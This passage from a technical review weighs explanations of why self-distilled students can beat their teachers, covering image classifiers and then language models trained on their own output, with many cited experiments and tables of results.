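Experiments with many networks give mixed results. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with and without a correction for the scale of the networks' output scores. The correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, so sharper networks sometimes made fewer errors. Sharpness correlated mostly with training settings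 such as the learning rate.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached 99%. With batches of 100 images, stronger SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it still lowered the eigenvalue, but test accuracy no longer improved and sometimes fell. Raising the learning rate produced the same pattern.

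Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find more favourable evidence in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* by combining sharpness with a measure of complexity, such as the overall size of the weights. They compare pairs of networks in which one is both flatter and simpler, and count how often that one has the larger gap between test and training loss. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the trace of the adaptive Hessian, but in only 3.4% when they measured it by the rise in loss after changing every weight at random by about half its size.

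This suggests that the Hessian can miss a real relationship because it covers too small a neighbourhood. But both measures worked well with batch normalization (3.5% and 3.0%), and no combination worked for one type of network without it. The gap in loss also differs from accuracy, because it grows when a network is overconfident in its mistakes.

### Cause or side effect

Pham and colleagues say that the flatter minima they found agree with the theory of stronger regularization in kernel regression. But in kernel regression, self-distillation doesn't change the Hessian of the training error, because the second derivatives of squared error depend only on the inputs, not on the labels or the weights. In the two-direction example with the signal in the strong direction, the student has a lower error than the teacher, although their Hessians are identical. So self-distillation can reduce the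 error without making the minimum flatter.

Adaptive sharpness does fall in this example, but only because the student's weights are smaller. Its trace, measured along the eigendirections, is twice the average squared prediction, so it falls whenever the predictions shrink. It falls even when the signal lies in the weak direction, where self-distillation nearly doubles the error. In this model, lower adaptive sharpness results from stronger regularization and doesn't indicate whether that regularization helps.

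Neural networks could be different, because their Hessian changes as they learn. Testing whether flatness causes the gain would require changing the flatness and the labels separately. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (2022) describes a penalty on the Hessian's trace that would make this possible. One group of networks would train on hard labels, with a penalty strong enough to make them as flat as self-distilled students. A second group would train on soft labels, with an extra loss term to keep them as sharp as their teacher. If flatness causes the gain, the first group should match the students' accuracy and the second should show no gain. The measure of flatness would have to correct for the sizes of the weights and scores, or the networks could reach the target just by rescaling them.

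None of the distillation papers above includes this experiment. The SAM networks of Pham and colleagues come closest to the first group, since they trained on hard labels and were flatter than the teacher. They beat the students even though they were less flat, so flatness as measured there can't be the only thing that matters.

Kaur and colleagues found that with very large batches, SAM still lowers the largest eigenvalue but no longer improves accuracy. This suggests a test that needs less compute, which is to try self-distillation at the same batch size. If it still helped, a lower largest eigenvalue would be an unlikely explanation for the gain.

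## Experiments that separate the explanations

Every explanation so far can account for a student that beats its teacher after one round, so another such result does little to separate them. Their predictions differ more about how the gain changes when an experiment varies something else.

| Explanation | Later rounds | Student shares teacher's starting weights | Kernel models | Clean labels | Closer match to the teacher |
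|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shrinkage | Gain, then decline | Same gain | Gain if the teacher is under-regularized | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
| Mixing of labels | Most of the change comes in round one | Same gain | Gain unless the penalty is already ideal | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
| Correction of wrong labels | Further gains for a few rounds | Same gain | Gain | Almost no gain | Smaller gain |
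| Information in soft labels | Little more | Same gain | Gain possible | Gain | Larger gain |
| Missed features | Further gains, each smaller than the last | Little or no gain | No gain | Gain | Larger gain, until the student loses its own features |
| Flatter minima | No more once flatness levels off | Same gain | No gain | Gain | No clear prediction |

The entries for shrinkage, mixing, label correction and missed features follow fairly directly from the mathematics. Those for soft labels and flat minima are looser, because these explanations are less specific about when the effect should be absent. The last column covers students that match the teacher more closely but not perfectly, since an exact copy would have the teacher's accuracy under any explanation. Several mechanisms may act at once, so a failed prediction is evidence that a mechanism isn't the main cause, but it doesn't show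 that the mechanism plays no part.

### Later rounds

Pham and colleagues trained chains of three students on CIFAR-10. With ResNet18, ξ = 0.5 and no data augmentation, the teacher and its successive students scored 95.57%, 95.84%, 95.60% and 95.59%, so the second round lost almost everything the first had gained. With augmentation and ξ = 0.8, the scores were 97.15%, 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%, and every round added something. (The paper's text has another series ending at 96.25%, but that is the accuracy of sharpness-aware minimization. The third student in that series scored 95.62%.)

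Each of these figures averages only three runs. Averaging over the three mixing weights as well (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) gives a steadier picture.

| Network | Augmentation | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No | 95.57 | 95.79 | 95.58 | 95.61 |
| VGG16 | No | 94.39 | 94.44 | 94.29 | 94.24 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 97.15 | 97.31 | 97.38 | 97.42 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 96.19 | 96.40 | 96.37 | 96.35 |

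The gain disappears after the first round without augmentation but lasts with it, and ResNet18 then gains another tenth of a point. The spread between runs is as high as 0.17 points, so many of the differences between neighbouring rounds could be due to chance. The rise from 97.24% to 97.44% is less likely to be, since it is about five times its standard error. However, Pham and colleagues selected each teacher by its test accuracy, so a teacher that matched the test set well by chance could have passed some of that advantage to its student.

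The results without augmentation don't fit a simple accumulation of features. If each round added half as much as the one before, as in the two-view model, accuracy at ξ = 0.5 should have risen from 95.84% to about 96.04%, but it fell to 95.59%. With augmentation, accuracy rose, but at ξ = 0.5 it reached 97.40% in one round and stayed there, and the final accuracies for the three weights were within 0.06 points of each other. That could mean there was little left to learn.

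The kernel results don't fully match the theory either. With ξ = 0.5, each round changes every shrinkage factor by less than half as much as the previous round did, so it is unlikely that a second round would cancel the first so exactly and a third would leave the result unchanged. The formula also gives each weight a different end point, equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 1.25, 2 and 5, though accuracy may be insensitive to the penalty over that range.

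The flatness measurements don't match the accuracy results either. The later students' minima stayed flatter than the teacher's, but without augmentation their accuracy fell to the teacher's level or below.

### Successive students and ordinary ensembles

Furlanello and colleagues had also averaged the outputs of all the models in a chain. Pham and colleagues compared this average with an ordinary ensemble of ResNet18 networks trained separately on the hard labels. The ordinary ensemble was more accurate at every stage and for all three mixing weights. The chain's average came closest when the students were trained with the most weight on the hard labels, and so depended least on their teachers.

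This is hard to reconcile with accumulation. If every student kept its teacher's features and added its own, the last model in the chain would have the features of all its predecessors, and the average should be about as good as an ordinary ensemble. But the average squared difference between a student's scores on test images and its teacher's shrank from round to round, which suggests that the models in a chain become more alike. The mixing formula predicts this convergence, but it would also happen if students simply copied more and more of the same thing.

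In another experiment, the teacher was an ensemble of two to nine independent networks, and the student improved as the ensemble grew. A student can therefore learn different things from independent networks, as the feature theory holds, but a chain of students doesn't seem to accumulate them. The ensemble always beat its student, which Pham and colleagues also count as evidence against the theory. That objection is weaker, because a real student may learn only some of the features reflected in its labels.

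### Students with the teacher's starting weights

According to the theory of missed features, a student that starts from its teacher's own starting weights should gain little.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, compared students that started from new random weights with students that started from the teacher's own initial weights. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 with pure distillation and ran ten trials for each group. The two groups agreed with the teacher's top class on 77.2% and 77.1% of test images, and their accuracy showed no observable difference. Sharing the starting weights made the student's internal features slightly more similar to the teacher's but had no visible effect on its predictions.

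A much larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. In their self-distillation experiments, the students and a control group trained on hard labels all started from their teacher's initial weights. On a dataset of spoken commands, the control networks scored 87.0% and the best distilled students 88.7%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 64.0% and 64.4% with augmentation, and distillation gave no gain without it.

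So students can improve even with the same starting weights as their teachers. It is still unclear whether they learn new features, because Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the students on examples in a different order than their teachers saw. Like different starting weights, chance differences in order could lead two networks to learn different features, even though the theorems don't include them. A stricter test would fix both the starting weights and the order, so that only the labels differ.

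Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that a network trained on hard labels on CIFAR-100 still benefited from switching to the teacher's predictions much later in training. They take this as a reason to doubt that better early feature learning explains the gain. But the student in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem also trains on hard labels first, so the result doesn't count against that particular theory.

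### Kernel models and clean labels

If the gain depends on learning features, models with fixed features shouldn't show it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with finite versions of the neural tangent kernel. They computed how sensitive the outputs of a network with random weights were to each weight, then trained only a linear function of these fixed features. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 test accuracies in percent.

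| Model | One model | Self-distilled | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, ResNet10-2 | 69.15 | 66.09 | 73.29 | 68.82 |
| Kernel, ResNet16-2 | 68.32 | 70.61 | 73.79 | 66.12 |
| Kernel, ResNet16-5 | 74.21 | 75.66 | 78.46 | 70.23 |
| Kernel, ResNet10-10 | 76.66 | 74.46 | 80.39 | 77.25 |
| Real network, ResNet-28-2 | 95.22 | 95.78 | 96.33 | 96.16 |
| Real network, ResNet-16-10 | 96.08 | 96.62 | 96.80 | 96.81 |

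The thirteen cases span both CIFAR datasets and include another type of model, one that trains only the last layer of a random network. Self-distillation lowered accuracy in ten of them, but raised it in all twelve comparisons with real networks.

As in the experiments on artificial data, however, the single-model column gives the best of ten kernel models but the average for the real networks. This makes the kernel students look worse than they are, but it probably can't explain losses of three or four points unless the kernel models varied a great deal. Chance may still play a large part, since the ResNet16-5 kernel model gained 1.5 points from a single model's labels but lost 4.0 points with the labels of a better ensemble.

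This doesn't refute the theory of repeated shrinkage for kernel models, because the theory predicts a mixture of gains and losses when some teachers' penalties are above their best value and others' are below it. In these experiments, a student with new random weights would also have a somewhat different kernel from its teacher's, a case the theory doesn't cover. A proper test would vary the penalty and check whether the gain changes sign where the teacher's error is lowest. Dang and colleagues found this sign change in ridge regression on the features of a trained network.

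The result is a greater problem for using kernel theory to explain real networks. On the same photographs, the networks always gained and the kernel models usually did not. Kernel theory could explain this only if all the networks were under-regularized and most of the kernel models weren't. The theory of missed features explains the difference directly. It also explains why an ensemble of kernel models could be four points better than one model while a student couldn't match the ensemble, because a student with fixed features can't learn the other models' features.

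The flatter-minima explanation passes this test too, if only because the Hessian in kernel regression doesn't depend on the labels. Label correction is harder to judge because CIFAR's labels contain few errors. But the kernel results agree with those of Takanami and colleagues and of Das and Sanghavi, whose linear models also gained almost nothing from self-distillation when the labels were clean.

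It is less clear whether label correction adds much to the gain in a whole network. An experiment could test this by training all the layers at several noise levels and tuning the teacher's weight decay at each level, so that noise and under-regularization don't increase together.

### Labels that contain no information

Experiments with shuffled soft labels had already shown that a student can gain without learning which classes resemble each other. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept the distillation loss but removed the teacher, replacing its predictions with equal probabilities for every class, which amounts to label smoothing. With ten classes and ξ = 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each wrong class.

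The table gives test accuracies in percent for the first teacher in each setting, using the best of three mixing weights for each kind of label. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Data and network | Hard labels | Teacher's labels | Uniform labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| TinyImageNet with augmentation, ResNet50 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
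| Spoken commands, VGGish | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 |

Uniform labels can't correct a mistake, and they contain no information about similarities or features. They can only make the hard labels less extreme, yet here they did better than the teacher's labels in every row. The best weight was often small, and too much smoothing sharply reduced accuracy, which fell to 40.0% on augmented TinyImageNet at ξ = 0.9.

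The comparison puts soft labels at a disadvantage because all the main experiments used temperature 1. The SVHN teacher's average training loss was 0.0006, so its probabilities for the correct class were typically above 99.9% and the student's targets were nearly hard labels. Nearly hard targets can't explain the result on augmented TinyImageNet, however. The teacher's training loss there was 0.67 and its labels were soft, but uniform labels still did better by 1.3 points.

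Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, reach the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-100, baseline accuracy was 74.4%. Label smoothing raised it by 0.5 points and self-distillation by 2.1. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 0.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. They tuned the temperature separately for each dataset, which could account for much of the disagreement. Zhang and Sabuncu had also found that self-distillation worked better than an equal average amount of label smoothing.

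Their strongest evidence against the label-smoothing explanation comes from students trained on less data. When a student trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 photographs, the teacher's labels raised its accuracy by 25 points, compared with 0.4 for smoothing. But that teacher had trained on the whole dataset, so its labels could pass on what it had learned from the other nine tenths, as in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment.

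These experiments don't rule out that information in soft labels helps the student, especially at higher temperatures. But a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that it does, because uniform labels can produce a similar gain. The teacher's labels may still work differently from uniform ones. A fair comparison would tune the temperature and the smoothing strength with equal care.

### How closely students match their teachers

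Stanton and colleagues found that good students often don't have high fidelity to their teachers, even though distillation trains them to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. They used pure distillation with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, and enlarged the student's training set with artificial images that another network generated and the teacher labelled. As they added more images, the student agreed with its teacher more often on the test set, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. Even with the largest number of artificial images, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of the test photographs.

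In a simpler experiment, a small network was trained on 200 handwritten digits, and an identical network was then trained to copy it using hundreds of thousands of images. The student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time and was no more accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, students that matched it more closely were also more accurate, because the ensemble was much better than a single network trained alone.

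The students fail to match their teachers partly because their training falls short. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training data after 300 passes, and on only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the student still reached a different solution, but at 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A near-perfect match was therefore possible, but training from a random start didn't find it.

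They also separated fidelity from label quality. They trained teacher ensembles on one half of CIFAR-100 and gave students only the teacher's labels, either for the same half or for the other one. Students trained on the teacher's own half matched the teacher less closely but were more accurate. The likely reason is that the teacher had memorized the correct labels for that half, while its labels for new photographs included its mistakes. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' result for ridge regression, where training the student on the original inputs worked at least as well as training it on the same number of new ones.

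Mason-Williams and colleagues' results on augmented TinyImageNet show the same tension. Independent networks disagreed with the teacher on 19.6% of the test images, while students with ξ = 0.9 disagreed on 13.6%. The students were hardly more accurate, at 64.2% compared with 64.0% for the independent networks. Most of the extra agreement came from copied mistakes. Agreement rose by about 12 points on images the teacher got wrong, which implies a rise of less than 3 points on those it got right. Part of this difference arises because two networks of similar accuracy already agree on most of the images that either gets right, so agreement on those images has less room to rise.

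Lanzillotta and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation. They compared students trained on different amounts of data, most of them on less than their teacher. Copying the teacher closely makes sense when it has seen more data, as it does when the teacher is an ensemble. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance.

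In self-distillation proper, closer imitation seems to reduce the gain. This counts against the idea that a student improves mainly by learning what its labels contain. Shrinkage, mixing and label correction all predict this result. The missed-features theory is consistent with it only if the students had already passed the point where imitation makes them lose features of their own.

### Exaggerated confidence

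A student that differs from its teacher at random would do worse, so the differences must have some helpful pattern. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 20 combinations of data and network. For each example, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to the teacher's top class. In image classification, students were usually even less confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher's confidence was low. In most of the language tasks, students were even more confident than the teacher where its confidence was high.

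They trace this to gradient descent, which fits strong eigendirections first. In linear regression under gradient flow, if the teacher trains for time T and the student for time s, the student's factor is the product of the two early-stopping factors:

(1 − e^(−ds)) · (1 − e^(−dT))

Their theorem shows that whenever the student and an ordinary run have the same factor in one direction, the student has a strictly smaller factor in every weaker direction.

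In the two-direction example, if teacher and student both train for time 2.88, the student's factors are 0.891 in the strong direction and 0.063 in the weak one. An ordinary run with the same strong factor has a weak factor of 0.199. When the signal is in the strong direction, the student's error is 0.092, slightly below the 0.095 of the best single stopping time. So distillation under gradient descent can add to the benefit of early stopping, whereas with ridge penalties it did worse than early stopping alone. The student also has to stop early, because with unlimited training it would end up with the teacher's factors.

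The same process would produce both the gain and the poor fidelity, because a student that stops early hasn't finished fitting its labels, and the part it hasn't fitted lies mostly in the weak directions. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this effect in a small network trained with cross-entropy on handwritten digits. They projected the first layer's weights onto randomly chosen pairs of the data's eigendirections. In almost every pair, the student relied more on the stronger direction than the teacher did. This is more direct evidence for shrinkage in real networks than the rise and fall of accuracy over many rounds, but it covers only small networks, and the eigendirections are those of the raw inputs, not of learned features.

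The next experiment used CIFAR-100 with wrong labels added. The teacher was unsure about the mislabelled photographs, and the student gave the teacher's top class for them an even lower probability. The student beat the teacher by about 3 percentage points. Label correction and shrinkage make the same prediction here, as expected if label correction is a favourable case of shrinkage. The students that became more confident than their teachers in language tasks fit the shrinkage explanation less well, because every factor gets smaller in the linear model.

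### Teachers that fit their training data poorly

Extra shrinkage should hurt when the teacher has already shrunk too much. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two ResNet-56 teachers, one that classified all the CIFAR-100 training images correctly and one that had fitted only half of them. Students of the fully fitted teacher improved, while students of the other got worse. Switching students from the teacher's predictions to the hard labels halfway through training lowered accuracy with the fully fitted teacher and raised it with the other.

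This is close to what the mixing theory predicts for overfitted and underfitted teachers. It also supports Furlanello and colleagues' explanation of why their language students needed the original labels and their image students didn't. But it doesn't isolate shrinkage, because the poorly fitted teacher also gave its student more wrong labels, and any explanation would predict some harm from those.

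A ResNet18 classifies only 78% of its ImageNet training photographs correctly, and earlier work had found that self-distillation lowers its accuracy. Stanton and colleagues measured a small gain with ResNet-50, from 74.8% to 75.3%, perhaps because the larger network fits the training data better. They trained the teachers with weight decay, the usual penalty on the weights, but trained the students without it. If shrinkage produced the gain, that shrinkage must therefore have come from the teacher's labels or the limited training time.

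## Language models trained on their own output

The students in the image experiments had to learn their task from the beginning. Self-distillation of a language model usually starts from a finished model instead, so the student already has all of its teacher's weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these along an answer y gives the probability p(y) of the whole answer. If the model samples answers and then trains on them unchanged, the average gradient at the start is

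−Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = −∇Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. Apart from sampling noise, the first training step changes nothing.

A language model trained on its own output can improve only if the teacher's output distribution differs from the one the student starts with. Researchers create this difference by changing the sampling settings, by keeping only some of the samples, or by giving the teacher extra text, such as a worked solution, that the student never sees. The question is then what the change adds and whether the student learns it, whereas the puzzle in classical self-distillation was how a student could learn anything from labels that add no information.

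### Concentrating probability on likely answers

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study a model that selects among its own samples without outside help. They also start from the data processing inequality, and argue that the useful knowledge is already in the model but takes a lot of computation to reach. Scoring a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works.

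Suppose an answer can begin with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each of those answers has probability 0.2. B has only one continuation, so that answer has probability 0.4 and is the most likely. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and so never produces the B answer. Sampling at a temperature of ½ squares each token's probability and rescales, which lowers the chance of the B answer from 40% to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole answers would instead raise it to 57%.

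Huang and colleagues call training "sharpening" if it moves probability towards answers the model itself scores highly. In the simplest version, the model samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability, and trains on it. This works only if the best answer is among the samples. Fifty samples include it 99.5% of the time if its probability is 0.1, but only 5% of the time if its probability is 0.001.

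Their theorem makes this precise. Let y* be the most likely answer to a prompt, and let C be the average over prompts of 1/p(y*). Suppose the model draws N = N* · log(2/δ) answers for each of n prompts. Then the share of prompts on which the student gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with probability 1 − ρ, at most a constant times

log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn) + C/N*

where |Π| is the number of models the training could produce. The first term is the usual error from learning with n examples, and the second covers prompts where the samples missed y*. The theorem assumes that one of the possible models can reproduce the selected answers' distribution. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample and score answers needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C.

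The theorem is about likely answers, and only experiments can show whether those answers are correct. In the paper's experiments, taking the most probable of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many but not all of them. After training on the selected answers, the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose 19% above the original model's greedy decoding on competition mathematics and 2% on school mathematics. These are favourable cases, because the researchers chose combinations where selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

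Likelihood can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1, so short answers tend to score higher. When GPT-3.5 was tested on school mathematics, selecting the most likely answer from more samples lowered accuracy because it favoured answers that skipped the reasoning.

An outside check avoids this problem, but it also supplies information the model didn't have. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes self-distillation on generated programs that pass an execution check. Unlike in most of the image experiments, the gains accumulate over rounds. On all 25 held-out tasks, the resulting model beats one trained by ordinary supervision. Continued improvement is less surprising here because each round of checking adds new facts about which programs run.

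### Reshaping token probabilities

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained models on their own solutions to programming problems without checking whether the solutions were correct. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 problems, sampling with an altered temperature and truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained the model on the rest.

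The table gives results on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@5 is the percentage it solves at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
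| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

In all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1. Sharpening towards a single answer would tend to raise pass@1 more, because five nearly identical attempts are only slightly more likely than one to include a correct answer.

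Changing the original model's sampling temperature did not achieve the same result. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tried. Zhang and colleagues explored training settings on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the 55.3% score, and the best run in one search reached only 49.7%. But the model also improved from 45.8% to 54.3% on an earlier set of problems.

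They distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a little probability. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens lead to good solutions. A high temperature helps the model explore at forks, but it also makes wrong tokens more likely at locks.

For example, suppose the right token at a lock has probability 0.9, and a hundred wrong ones have 0.001 each. At a fork, three useful tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a hundred useless ones again have 0.001 each. The teacher generates the training samples at temperature 1, choosing only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the student learns the resulting distribution exactly, it gives the following probabilities.

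| Model and temperature | Right token at the lock | Useful tokens at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Original, T = 1 | 90% | 50%, 30%, 10% |
| Original, T = 2 | 23% | 15%, 12%, 7% |
| Student, T = 1 | 100% | 56%, 33%, 11% |
| Student, T = 2 | 100% | 45%, 35%, 20% |

The student can explore at the fork without making mistakes at the lock. In this example, though, a sampler that discarded the unlikely tokens before raising the temperature would do just as well without any training. Standard samplers apply the temperature first, as did the samplers used in the comparison with the original model.

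Zhang and colleagues also split the training loss at each position into three terms:

−log M + (1 − T) · H + T · KL + constant

Here T is the temperature used for the training samples, and M is the probability the student gives to the tokens that survived truncation. H is a Rényi entropy that measures how evenly the student spreads its probability over those tokens, and KL measures how far the student's distribution, softened by T, diverges from the teacher's. The first term removes probability from the discarded tokens. If T is above 1, the second rewards a more even spread among the rest. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third starts at zero, so the student has nothing to learn, as in the gradient calculation.

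In a stress test, the researchers sampled at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and others drifted into multilingual gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%, so correct programs can't be the main source of the gain.

Their own explanation may not fully account for this result either. Without truncation, M is always 1 and the first term disappears. A student that fitted the samples exactly would be the original model at temperature 2, and sampling from it at 0.9 would be the same as sampling from the original at 1.8. Training would then achieve nothing that a change of temperature couldn't. So unless the original model does equally well at some setting they didn't try, part of the gain must come from the student's failure to fit its samples exactly. Imperfect imitation also seemed to help in the image experiments.

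### Teachers that have read the solution

A worked solution gives the teacher information that the student lacks. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the solution added to its prompt. The student attempts a problem, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in the attempt, and the student trains to match them. If the student writes "so x = 4" and the solution says x = 6, the teacher should give "4" a lower probability. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, note that the teacher's initial advantage comes entirely from this extra context.

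But in the best-known experiments the teacher had a second advantage. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the answer, and this mode was on for the teacher and off for the student. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two advantages by giving the teacher the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution, each with thinking on and off. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B students across three mathematics competitions, with their thinking mode off.

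| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The model scored 19.3% before training. Students learned almost nothing from the solutions when the teacher's thinking mode was off. When it was on, they improved greatly even if the solution was irrelevant, and they improved most when there was no solution.

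The results were similar across four model sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Turning on the teacher's thinking mode added 7.6, 22.9, 17.3 and 28.9 points to the students' accuracy. Swapping the right solution for a wrong one changed accuracy by 2.15 points in the smallest model and by at most 0.2 points in the others.

The students seem to have learned to think even with thinking mode off. Their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% contained a stray marker that normally closes the thinking section. The original Qwen3-8B already scored 63.1% with thinking mode on, so distillation recovered only part of an ability the model already had in that mode. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested the students with thinking mode on, the gains were small except in the smallest model, and again did not depend on the solution.

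A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows the teacher one of the student's successful attempts, along with error messages from running the student's code. Its reported gains came from tests on the same programming problems it had trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems for testing. On these, SDPO lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that pass their tests, improved all three. On the training problems, SDPO raised accuracy by about 17 to 18 points, even on test cases the models had not seen, so the models had learned to solve those particular problems.

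Extra context can still teach a model something new. Zuin and colleagues trained models on tasks that contradict what they had already learned, such as arithmetic in base nine, or finding positions on a grid after an undisclosed rotation of the compass. Both models initially scored below 2% on the compass task. Existing habits cannot produce an unfamiliar rule, so any gain on this task must come from the context. In the 1,200 runs, students learned the contradictory rules much better when the teacher wrote the training text than when it scored the student's own attempts. The difference was smaller on ordinary tasks. A student that has not learned the rule rarely writes anything close to the right answer, so the teacher has few useful attempts to score.

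*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows why scoring the student's attempts has this limit. For several common distillation losses, the gradient for a token's score is multiplied by the student's own probability for that token. If that probability is 0.0001, even a strong signal from the teacher in the token's favor hardly changes it in one step. Training therefore mostly amplifies tokens that already had a reasonable probability under the student, which is close to sharpening.

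### Good solvers and poor teachers

A context that helps the teacher solve more problems does not necessarily make it a better teacher. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, tested a model on 725 competition problems. Without help, the model solved 76.4% of them at least once in eight attempts. It solved 95.9% with the full solution in its prompt and 99.4% with a plan of the solution. Yet students of the teachers given this help scored 56% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with a baseline of 66%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the ten-point difference is about three problems.

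Some of the students' answers referred to "the given solution", although the students had seen only the question. Du and colleagues then let a teacher continue the student's text for up to 16 tokens from points where the two disagreed strongly. In these continuations, they counted 64 signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 explicit references to material that only the teacher could see. Much of what the student was learning to imitate therefore made sense only with access to that material.

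In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite combination, a context that helped the teacher less but trained better students. They had the model write easier problems related to the one it was stuck on, then showed the teacher worked solutions to those. The teacher solved barely more of the original problems than the 46% it solved without help, whereas it solved most of them when shown a solution to the problem itself. But with thinking mode off throughout, the students' average accuracy was higher when the teacher saw the easier problems than when it saw the correct solution, by 9.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.0 for the 8-billion one.

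The teacher's context matters in some settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving the teacher a solution ties its scores to one path, which the student can't see, while giving it worked examples helps it judge the student's own steps. With thinking mode on, however, the choice of context changed accuracy by only about half a point, which agrees with the small differences Adhinarta and colleagues found in that mode.

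The best context also depends on the student. Armandpour and colleagues estimated which change at each token would most increase the student's chance of success, then measured how well the change produced by the teacher's scores agreed with it, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Replacing a full solution in the context with a summary nearly doubled the agreement for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, but slightly reduced it for one of 0.6 billion. The teacher's scores were also more useful on attempts that ended in a wrong answer. For the smaller model on a reading task, agreement averaged 0.044 on wrong attempts and 0.011 on correct ones. Both values are low, so most of the teacher's signal had little to do with getting the answer right.

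Adhinarta and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole training steps. In the Qwen3 models, the OPSD updates pointed away from the direction that would raise accuracy on new problems, whichever solution the teacher saw. This was equally true when the teacher had thinking mode on, even though those students improved by 14 to 25 points in the table above. The direction of the first step therefore does not reliably predict the final result when training changes the model's whole style of answering.

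### Lost expressions of uncertainty

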